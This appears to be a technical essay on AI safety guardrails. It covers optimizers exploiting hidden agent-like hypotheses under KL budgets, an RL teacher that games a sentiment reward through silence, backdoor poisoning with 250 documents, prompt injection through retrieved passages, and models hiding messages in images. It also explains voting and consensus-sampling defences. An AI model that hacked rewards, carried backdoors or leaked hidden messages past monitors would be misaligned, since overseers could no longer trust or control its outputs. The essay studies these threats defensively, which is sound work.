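A guardrail only reads a predictor's probabilities, but developers also use predictors to build systems that search for high-scoring outputs. They may generate many outputs and keep the best, or train a second system to score highly while staying close to the predictor. Below, "the optimizer" means any process that selects outputs for their score. Averaging stops a hypothesis of weight w from moving any of the predictor's probabilities by more than w, but if an agent-steered hypothesis produces high-scoring outputs, the optimizer can make those outputs common.

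### The cost of following one hypothesis

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn more reward. Designers rarely manage to write down a reward that covers everything they want, so they often penalise the system for departing from a base model that only predicts what people would write. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the trained system writes text x with probability π(x) and the base model writes it with probability M(x), then

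KL(π‖M) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / M(x)),

summed over all texts. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is the average amount of evidence a reader of the trained system's text would get that the trained system wrote it and not the base model. A coin that always lands heads diverges from a fair coin by one bit per toss, because each head doubles the odds that the coin isn't fair.

Now let M be a posterior average that includes a hypothesis of weight w, and let A(x) be the probability this hypothesis gives to text x. By the inequality behind the log-loss guarantee, M(x) ≥ w · A(x) for every text. The ratio A(x)/M(x) therefore never exceeds 1/w, which gives

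KL(A‖M) ≤ log(1/w).

An optimizer can imitate the hypothesis perfectly, for a text of any length, for a total penalty of log(1/w). If w is 2^-20, or about one in a million, the penalty is 20 bits. Over 10,000 tokens that averages 0.002 bits per token, and a designer who monitored only the per-token penalty would probably notice nothing. The total stays fixed because the base model shifts its weight to the agent's hypothesis as the text accumulates.

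Averaging can't make this imitation harder without also making it harder for an improbable true hypothesis to dominate the predictions, because the same inequality holds for every hypothesis of that weight, true or malicious.

### Waiting for something new

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a dangerous hypothesis is always available if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Their imitator averages over all programs, as the universal prior does. For any program that predicts what the people will do, the average also includes a modified version that switches to reward-seeking actions once some event E has happened. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If the modification adds Δ bits, the modified program has at least 2^−Δ times the original's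 weight.

The same instruction can be added to every program in the average. Together, the modified programs hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all switch to the same behaviour when E happens. An optimizer can then adopt that behaviour using at most Δ bits of its budget, even if the trusted people would never act that way. Until E happens, it can copy the base model exactly, using none of its budget.

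Δ has to cover a description of E, a description of the reward, a number specifying how good a strategy to search for, and a fixed amount of code for the search. Δ doesn't depend on how long the optimizer runs. If Δ were 300 bits, it would average 0.0003 bits per action over a million actions.

More training data hardly helps, because it only means that E has to be something that hasn't happened yet, which may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a given time step counts as an event, and some very late steps, such as step 10^100, have very short descriptions. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

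More data also brings the imitator closer to the person it imitates, but only by a measure that doesn't limit how far an optimizer can diverge from that person. Suppose a trusted clerk never deletes records, and the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.001. The clerk's divergence from the imitator is only 0.0014 bits, which is excellent by the standard of the imitator's training. An optimizer that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the clerk, because it sometimes deletes records.

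The theorem shows that a high-scoring strategy with a small penalty exists. Its existence is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the optimizer is capable enough to find the strategy. Cohen and colleagues assume both and call the first fairly plausible. They expect the fixed part of Δ to be small but concede that the number guiding the search is hard to interpret, and nobody has worked out Δ for a realistic case.

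### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was then near the state of the art. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a system trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

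The researchers first tried the standard method, a fixed penalty for each token's divergence from the base model. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when the penalty was high enough to prevent this, the teacher learned nothing. They therefore built a teacher that couldn't exceed a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) over the whole conversation.

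With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of its budget on the same switch and succeeded part of the time.

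GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the divergence per token halved, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

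With a budget of 10 nats, training can turn something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations into something the trained system always does. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated the probability of this simple pattern, and training exploited the error.

This is good evidence that an optimizer can steer a predictor into a simple, unlikely pattern with a small one-off sacrifice. It is weaker evidence for the full theorem, because silence involves no hidden agent and its simplicity didn't come from earning a high reward, which is the connection the proof relies on. The results also come from only six runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh whose teacher had earned too little reward.

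### Changes since 2024

The 2024 paper described KL penalties as standard for all leading language models, which is no longer true. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training runs from 2025 that succeeded without one, including some whose developers argued that a large divergence is fine if it improves reasoning. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because limiting a system's divergence doesn't correct the score it is trained to maximize. Dropping the penalty removes a weak limit on the optimizer, so it doesn't answer the 2024 argument.

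Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the averaged base model with the cautious imitator. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis in its top set, so if the true hypothesis is in that set, no action gets a higher probability than the trusted person would give it. A system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person. Limiting the first to 10 bits therefore limits the second to at most 10 bits, and an action the person would never take stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues describe this as changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

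This rule sometimes requires the optimizer to stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator at scale. A collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the collection covers every important possibility.

Later work applies similar caution to flawed scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the scorer to avoid overestimating. With an ordinary scorer, systems trained with a KL penalty did much better than those without, but with the cautious scorer the penalty made results worse. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several models on separate parts of the data and combine them by a worst-case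 rule that favours outputs on which they agree. Neither paper tests whether an optimizer can find an agent hidden in the base model.

### Best-of-n and quantilizers

An optimizer can work without training by drawing n outputs from the predictor and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Each draw comes from the agent-steered hypothesis with probability w, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − w)^n. This is about n · w while that product is small, and about 63% when n reaches 1/w. If w is one in a million, a 63% chance requires a million draws. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a general formula in which the number of draws grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Reaching 99% therefore takes only about 4.6 times as many draws as reaching 63%.

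If one of ten draws comes from the agent, averaging them gives its output a tenth of the weight. Under best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring draw, the agent determines the whole answer if its output scores highest. Best-of-n would be safer than a single draw if the scorer reliably recognised harmful outputs, because the agent's output could then win only if all n draws came from the agent. But an agent that chooses outputs for their effects and knows how the scorer works would write whatever scores well.

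Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a gentler optimizer called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as a prediction of what a person would do. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, concludes that choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of following the base distribution. If an agent steers a hypothesis with weight w, the chance of choosing that hypothesis's output is at most w/q. When w is as large as q, the agent's outputs can fill the whole top fraction, so the limit gives no protection.

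The table assumes that w is one in a million and that the agent's outputs always score highest.

| How the output is chosen | Highest chance of getting the agent's output |
|---|---|
| One draw | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best of 10 draws | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best of 1,000,000 draws | 63% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Training with a KL budget of 3.3 bits | 20% |
| Training with a KL budget of 20 bits | 100% |

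A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% also has a KL divergence from the base model of at most 3.3 bits, yet training with the same KL limit can make the agent's output about 20,000 times as likely as the quantilizer can. KL divergence is an average, so the optimizer can stay close to the base model 80% of the time and follow the agent in the other 20%, whereas the quantilizer's limit applies to each output separately. Best-of-n has both kinds of limit. It makes no output more than n times as likely, and its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, a bound that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites from earlier work. For a million draws this is about 18.5 bits, slightly less than the divergence from imitating the agent completely.

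Training a model on its own successful outputs is another form of selection. By Bayes' rule, if 1% of outputs succeed, training on only the successes makes any output at most 100 times as likely. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that this training is equivalent to optimizing under a constraint that heavily penalises making rare actions common, and calls the method cautious for that reason.

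Repeated selection weakens all of these limits. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A system that chooses from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular series of actions up to ten billion times as likely. If it instead chooses one complete ten-step plan from the top 10% of plans, the increase is at most tenfold.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although it was meant to move forward without falling. In another, a pinball player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer that chose from the top 1% of human demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers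 did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory gives a useful guarantee only if the score can't understate an action's true value by more than a fixed amount. Pinball met this condition, but the quantilizers did best at hopping, which didn't meet it and so had no useful guarantee. This is possible because the guarantee concerns the worst case, and none of the people who gave demonstrations were trying to exploit the selection.

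### Searching through plans with a probability-only predictor

A predictor that only reports probabilities doesn't write any of the outputs that an optimizer might select. Suppose a user lists some plans, asks how likely each is to succeed and picks the one with the highest answer. Write B for the benign hypotheses' probability of success and A for the agent's. If plan a wins and b is any other plan, then

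(1 − w) · B(a) + w · A(a) ≥ (1 − w) · B(b) + w · A(b).

Since the two values of A differ by at most 1, it follows that

B(b) − B(a) ≤ w / (1 − w).

Under the benign hypotheses, the winning plan's probability of success is therefore at most w/(1 − w) below that of the best plan on the list. With w at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.0101, however long the list is. This is an advantage over best-of-n, in which a longer search gives the agent more control.

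The limit applies only to what the query asks about. Among ten billion plans, thousands may have a chance of success within 0.01 of the best, and the agent can decide which of them is chosen. Some might succeed while causing damage the user never asked about. A separate query about harm would help, because the guardrail's limit on hiding danger also holds for every plan on the list, but only for harms that the query covers.

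The limit also weakens if the score isn't a probability. Suppose the user ranks plans by the expected number of lives saved, and the best honest plan saves 100. An agent with a weight of one in a million can claim that some other plan saves a billion. That adds 1,000 to the other plan's expected total, so that plan ranks first even if it saves nobody under the benign hypotheses. Capping the possible payoff restores a limit of w/(1 − w) times the cap.

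If the predictor treats a plan as evidence, a long search can also find strange plans that raise w itself, as other improbable conditions can. The predictor can avoid this by predicting what would happen if somebody carried out the plan, without treating the plan's existence as evidence. The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design does this when it predicts what would follow from releasing an answer.

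Searching for the plan that a trained network rates highest exploits the network's errors, even when no agents are involved. Suppose a million plans are equally good, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The search will pick the plan with the largest overestimate, which will be about 0.05. Some errors will be much larger if the list includes plans unlike anything in the training data.

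Bengio and colleagues require the scaffolding, meaning the code around the predictor, to select outputs only by explicit criteria that people can audit. Auditors can establish what a search is maximising, but a long enough search can produce bad results even when the criterion is acceptable. The safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A search for the best-scoring plan can turn those mistakes into a consistent bias towards plans whose dangers the predictor underestimates.

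If a language model drafts the plans, an agent in that model can write some of them, and the best-of-n arithmetic applies to the drafts. The predictor's estimates still limit how bad the selected plan can be, to the extent that they are accurate.

Users can reduce the remaining risk by searching less aggressively. If one plan in a million has a badly inflated estimate, taking the best of a million randomly proposed plans will select such a plan 63% of the time. Choosing at random from the top 10% will select one at most once in 100,000 times, but the chosen plan will usually be good rather than the best.

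## Poisoned models and votes among models

Researchers can test some of these ideas on trained systems by poisoning them, which means adding bad examples to their training data. A poisoned model may have a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase and then does what the attacker wanted. This is much like a hypothesis that deviates only once, on a decisive query. Experiments with backdoors show how little data it takes to control a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, and work on defences shows when a vote among models can prevent this.

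### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. This behavior does little harm but is easy to measure. They trained 72 models in all, three for each setup, with different random seeds.

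The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

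The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They gave a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, or with a similar phrase in its place, the models nearly always behaved normally.

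Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They planted only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones, such as taking a malicious action only in certain situations, might require more poisoned documents.

### What clean data can and can't rule out

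Two hypotheses about the training text differ only in what follows the trigger phrase. The clean hypothesis predicts ordinary text, while the backdoored one predicts gibberish. Both predict documents without the trigger equally well, so only the poisoned documents can distinguish between them.

Suppose the backdoored hypothesis takes 200 more bits to describe than the clean one, and each poisoned document provides 10 bits of evidence for it. After 20 poisoned documents the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 30 the odds are 2^100 to 1 in favour of the backdoor. The amount of clean text doesn't affect these odds, which would explain why the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow.

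But by the end of training the backdoored hypothesis has nearly all the posterior mass, not a small mass w, because gibberish really does follow the trigger in this training text. A perfect weighted average over all hypotheses would also predict gibberish. The poisoned documents are a tiny share of the data, but they are the only ones that contain the trigger. If the same phrase had also appeared in 750 ordinary documents, the best prediction would have been about a 25% chance of gibberish. The study therefore supports the claim that a small minority of the data can control the predictions on a few chosen inputs, but it doesn't show that a hypothesis with a small posterior mass can do so when the predictor averages.

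The comparison with Bayesian updating is inexact in other ways. An exact Bayesian could learn such a simple rule from a handful of documents, whereas 100 weren't enough for these networks. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the English-to-German backdoor, even though text without the trigger is equally likely under both hypotheses. The networks were forgetting, which doesn't happen in Bayesian updating. Also, no agent chooses a backdoored model's answers, because the attacker fixes the behaviour in advance, so the model can't adapt it to a situation the attacker didn't foresee.

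### One vote for each part of the data

If a few hundred documents can poison a model of any size, a natural defence is to let each document reach only one of several models. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and return the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others and can change only one model's vote.

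Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for yes. If an attacker corrupts n of the parts, the worst that can happen is that n models switch from yes to no. The count is then 700 − n to 300 + n, and yes still wins if

700 − n > 300 + n, or n < 200.

With 199 corrupted parts, the vote is 501 to 499. With 200 it is a tie, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works, and no matter how many bad examples each corrupted part contains. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another that may belong to a different part.

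The certificate is the earlier bound on averages in another form. Each model has a weight of 0.001, so 199 corrupted models can change each answer's share of the vote by at most 0.199. They can therefore reduce the lead of 0.4 by at most 0.398, which is too little to change the result. A user who followed one randomly chosen model would lose this protection, and the attack could raise their chance of getting a no from 30% to 49.9%.

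The calculation also works when the votes come from models that may already be poisoned. A user who sees a vote of 700 to 300 knows that replacing any 199 of the parts with clean ones would not change the answer, even if the input contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes the same point about backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data.

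Levine and Feizi tested the method on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many training images can be added or removed with the vote still certifiably correct for half of the test images.

| Images | Models voting | One model's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
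| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Objects | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

With k models, the certificate can never exceed about k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many models, and each then learns from less data. This hardly matters for classifying digits, where 3,000 models that are each right about half the time reach 93% accuracy by voting. For classifying objects, adding models weakened the certificate because the votes became too evenly divided.

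If an attacker can change only the labels, the models can share everything they learn from the unlabelled images, and the trade-off almost disappears. In this setting, one thousand models classified 89% of the object images correctly, and for half of the images, changing 392 labels would not have changed the result.

### What later work changed

The certificate assumes that a single bad example is enough to take over a model, which is probably far too pessimistic. If someone scattered 250 bad documents at random over 1,000 parts of the training data, the documents would land in about 221 parts, more than the certificate allows. But nearly all of those parts would contain only one or two bad documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 weren't enough to plant their backdoor. A model trained on a thousandth of the data might be easier to poison, so their result may not apply to it.

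For attacks that change only labels, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to turn each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. They then find the fewest changes that would reverse the overall result. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3. The old certificate covers only one changed label. If each model's vote takes at least 40 changed labels to turn, the new one covers 79, because the attacker has to turn two votes even to force a tie. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, for the median image, than 1,000 models did. The calculation is exact only for idealised networks of infinite width, and they use looser estimates for ordinary ones.

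Improving the vote itself may be harder. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as much as possible from little data. Some data is also hard to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify items partly by the links between them. Simply splitting the links among more than about 30 models made the vote less accurate than a basic network. The paper's improved method brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% in most cases. But if an attacker could tamper with both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were certified against even one change.

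Language models raise a further difficulty because changing one word changes everything the model writes after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token and add the winner to the text before voting on the next one. They certify stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that a particular harmful text can't appear. Validity is easier to guarantee because an attacker has to gather votes for that specific text.

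They first tested validity on a model that chooses a software tool for each task. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a billion-parameter language model. For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

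In a second test, they trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between replies. The best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens of a reply would stay the same with one bad example, and about the first token with nine. Their basic validity certificate ruled out a chosen harmful reply for 20 to 25 tokens with one bad example, and for eight or nine tokens with nine bad examples.

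The votes did much better against an actual attack than these figures suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which would contaminate all 20 parts and leave no certificate. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote. However, an attack designed with the vote in mind might succeed more often, and Ghitu and Wicker still list backdoors with triggers as an open challenge.

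### Models that share their data

All of Ghitu and Wicker's models start from the same base model, so the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If the base model's original training text contained a backdoor, all 500 copies could inherit it and vote for the output it triggers.

Models can learn the same backdoor even without a common base model. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the three models in each setup started from different random seeds, yet all three learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents. All three would write gibberish after the trigger, so neither a vote among them nor repeated samples from one of them would offer protection.

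Even when models share only part of their training data, one bad document can reach many of them. If each of 1,000 models trains on a random half of the data, the document reaches about 500. The method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also reuses examples across models, but it controls which models receive each one, so one bad example can affect only a known number of votes.

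Training the models on separate data also doesn't protect against an agent-steered hypothesis that gets its weight from the prior. If the way the networks learn favours such a hypothesis, a thousand models trained on a thousand clean parts could all arrive at it. They would then all give the same answer to a decisive query. The certificate would correctly guarantee that corrupting 499 parts couldn't change that answer, but the answer would still come from the agent.

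### Ten web pages, ten answers

Voting can also protect a system from bad information that arrives only when someone asks a question. Many chatbots look up relevant passages before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the model processes all the passages together, one malicious page can determine the answer, for example by including a command to ignore the model's instructions. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

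For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote among the passages it retrieves. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and an attacker inserted one of them. If the other nine support the right answer by 6 to 3, the inserted passage can only make the vote 6 to 4. It adds one vote but can't change the others, so the right answer still wins if it leads by at least two votes among the other passages.

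Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG collects the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. It then prompts the model to answer using only the remaining keywords. If only the malicious passage mentions Mount Fuji, that name is discarded before the final step.

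In the other version, the model reads each passage alone, and the system adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the top token leads by more than a set margin, the system writes it. Otherwise, the system can use the token the model would choose without any passages.

Each passage that RobustRAG uses keeps the same weight at every token. A malicious passage therefore can't gain influence by predicting the first half of the answer well, as a possible author can in an ordinary language model's average.

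Xiang and colleagues tested the system on sets of 100 questions, with one malicious passage among ten. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the vote answered 81% of multiple-choice questions correctly when there was no attack, and guaranteed a correct answer to 71% whatever the malicious passage contained. For short written answers, the keyword version got 71% right and guaranteed 38%. An ordinary RAG system got 69% right and guaranteed no correct answers. Two known attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in the worst cases, and RobustRAG reduced their success rate to 15% or less.

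The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are malicious. Passages can also share an error without any attack. If six websites have copied the same false claim from a seventh, RobustRAG counts seven votes for it.

### Sampling only where models agree

Votes and keyword counts work best for short answers. Two good models will almost never produce exactly the same long program or image, so there are no matching outputs to count. Inspecting the output may not help either, because a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image so well that no inspection will find it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares the probabilities the models give to the same output.

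The designers have k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then asks every model how likely it would have been to produce that output, and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to R times in total. If it rejects all R outputs, it abstains and returns nothing.

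Suppose the designers trust two of three models. If the models assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output, the two lowest average 0.15 and all three average 0.2, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.15/0.2, or 75%. If a hostile model always writes an output that the other two would never write, the two lowest probabilities are 0, so the algorithm never accepts that output.

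The guarantee follows from multiplying two numbers. In each round, the chance of drawing an output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities. This can't be more than the average probability that the s safe models give to the same output. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives

chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

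If the safe models produce something harmful one time in a million and R is 10, the chance that consensus sampling returns something harmful is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do. Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, because the bound holds for every possible set of outputs. If one of three models is hostile, choosing a model at random would return the hostile output a third of the time. Like the cautious imitator, consensus sampling avoids this by relying on low probabilities instead of the average. With s = 1 it uses only the lowest probability, so a single hostile model can make it abstain every time.

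Kalai and colleagues tried this with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each one. The number wasn't visible, but a decoder recovered it every time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a number hidden in it. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 10% with three and none with four.

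This was an easy test, as the researchers say. The ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the hostile source put all its probability on a single image. The test also used only 30 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as about 12%.

The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a hostile model can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, which is 4 bits if R is 15. The card number is 67 bits long, so it could leak in as few as 17 answers at that rate.

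### Why safe models have to overlap

If every model is unsafe on some prompt, consensus sampling will be unsafe too. The algorithm also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same outputs. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

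With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% for ten rounds. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can lower both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk for the same models.

Safe models can easily have no overlap. If one always writes "Mount Everest" and the other always writes "Everest", they agree on the answer, but the algorithm treats the two outputs as unrelated. Longer texts offer more chances to differ, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained in the same way overlapped very little. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, because agreeing on the answer means giving it similar probabilities.

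One version of the method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reduces abstention with a coin flip after R rejections, which decides whether to abstain or return one of the rejected outputs. This halves the abstention rate, but Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't cover outputs that their test rejected, so the change needs its own safety argument.

The need for overlap also conflicts with the need for separate data. To get a backdoor past consensus sampling, an attacker has to plant it in more than k − s of the models, or two of the three in the example. If all three developers train on the same public text, a few hundred poisoned documents might be enough. Training on different text makes a shared backdoor less likely, but it also makes the models write differently, so the algorithm abstains more often.

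Kalai and colleagues suggest letting several large models give short hints to a small one, which then writes the output. They think a small model is unlikely to hide messages of its own, and having it write every output should increase the overlap. A hostile hint could still mislead the small model. They leave the design of such systems to future work.
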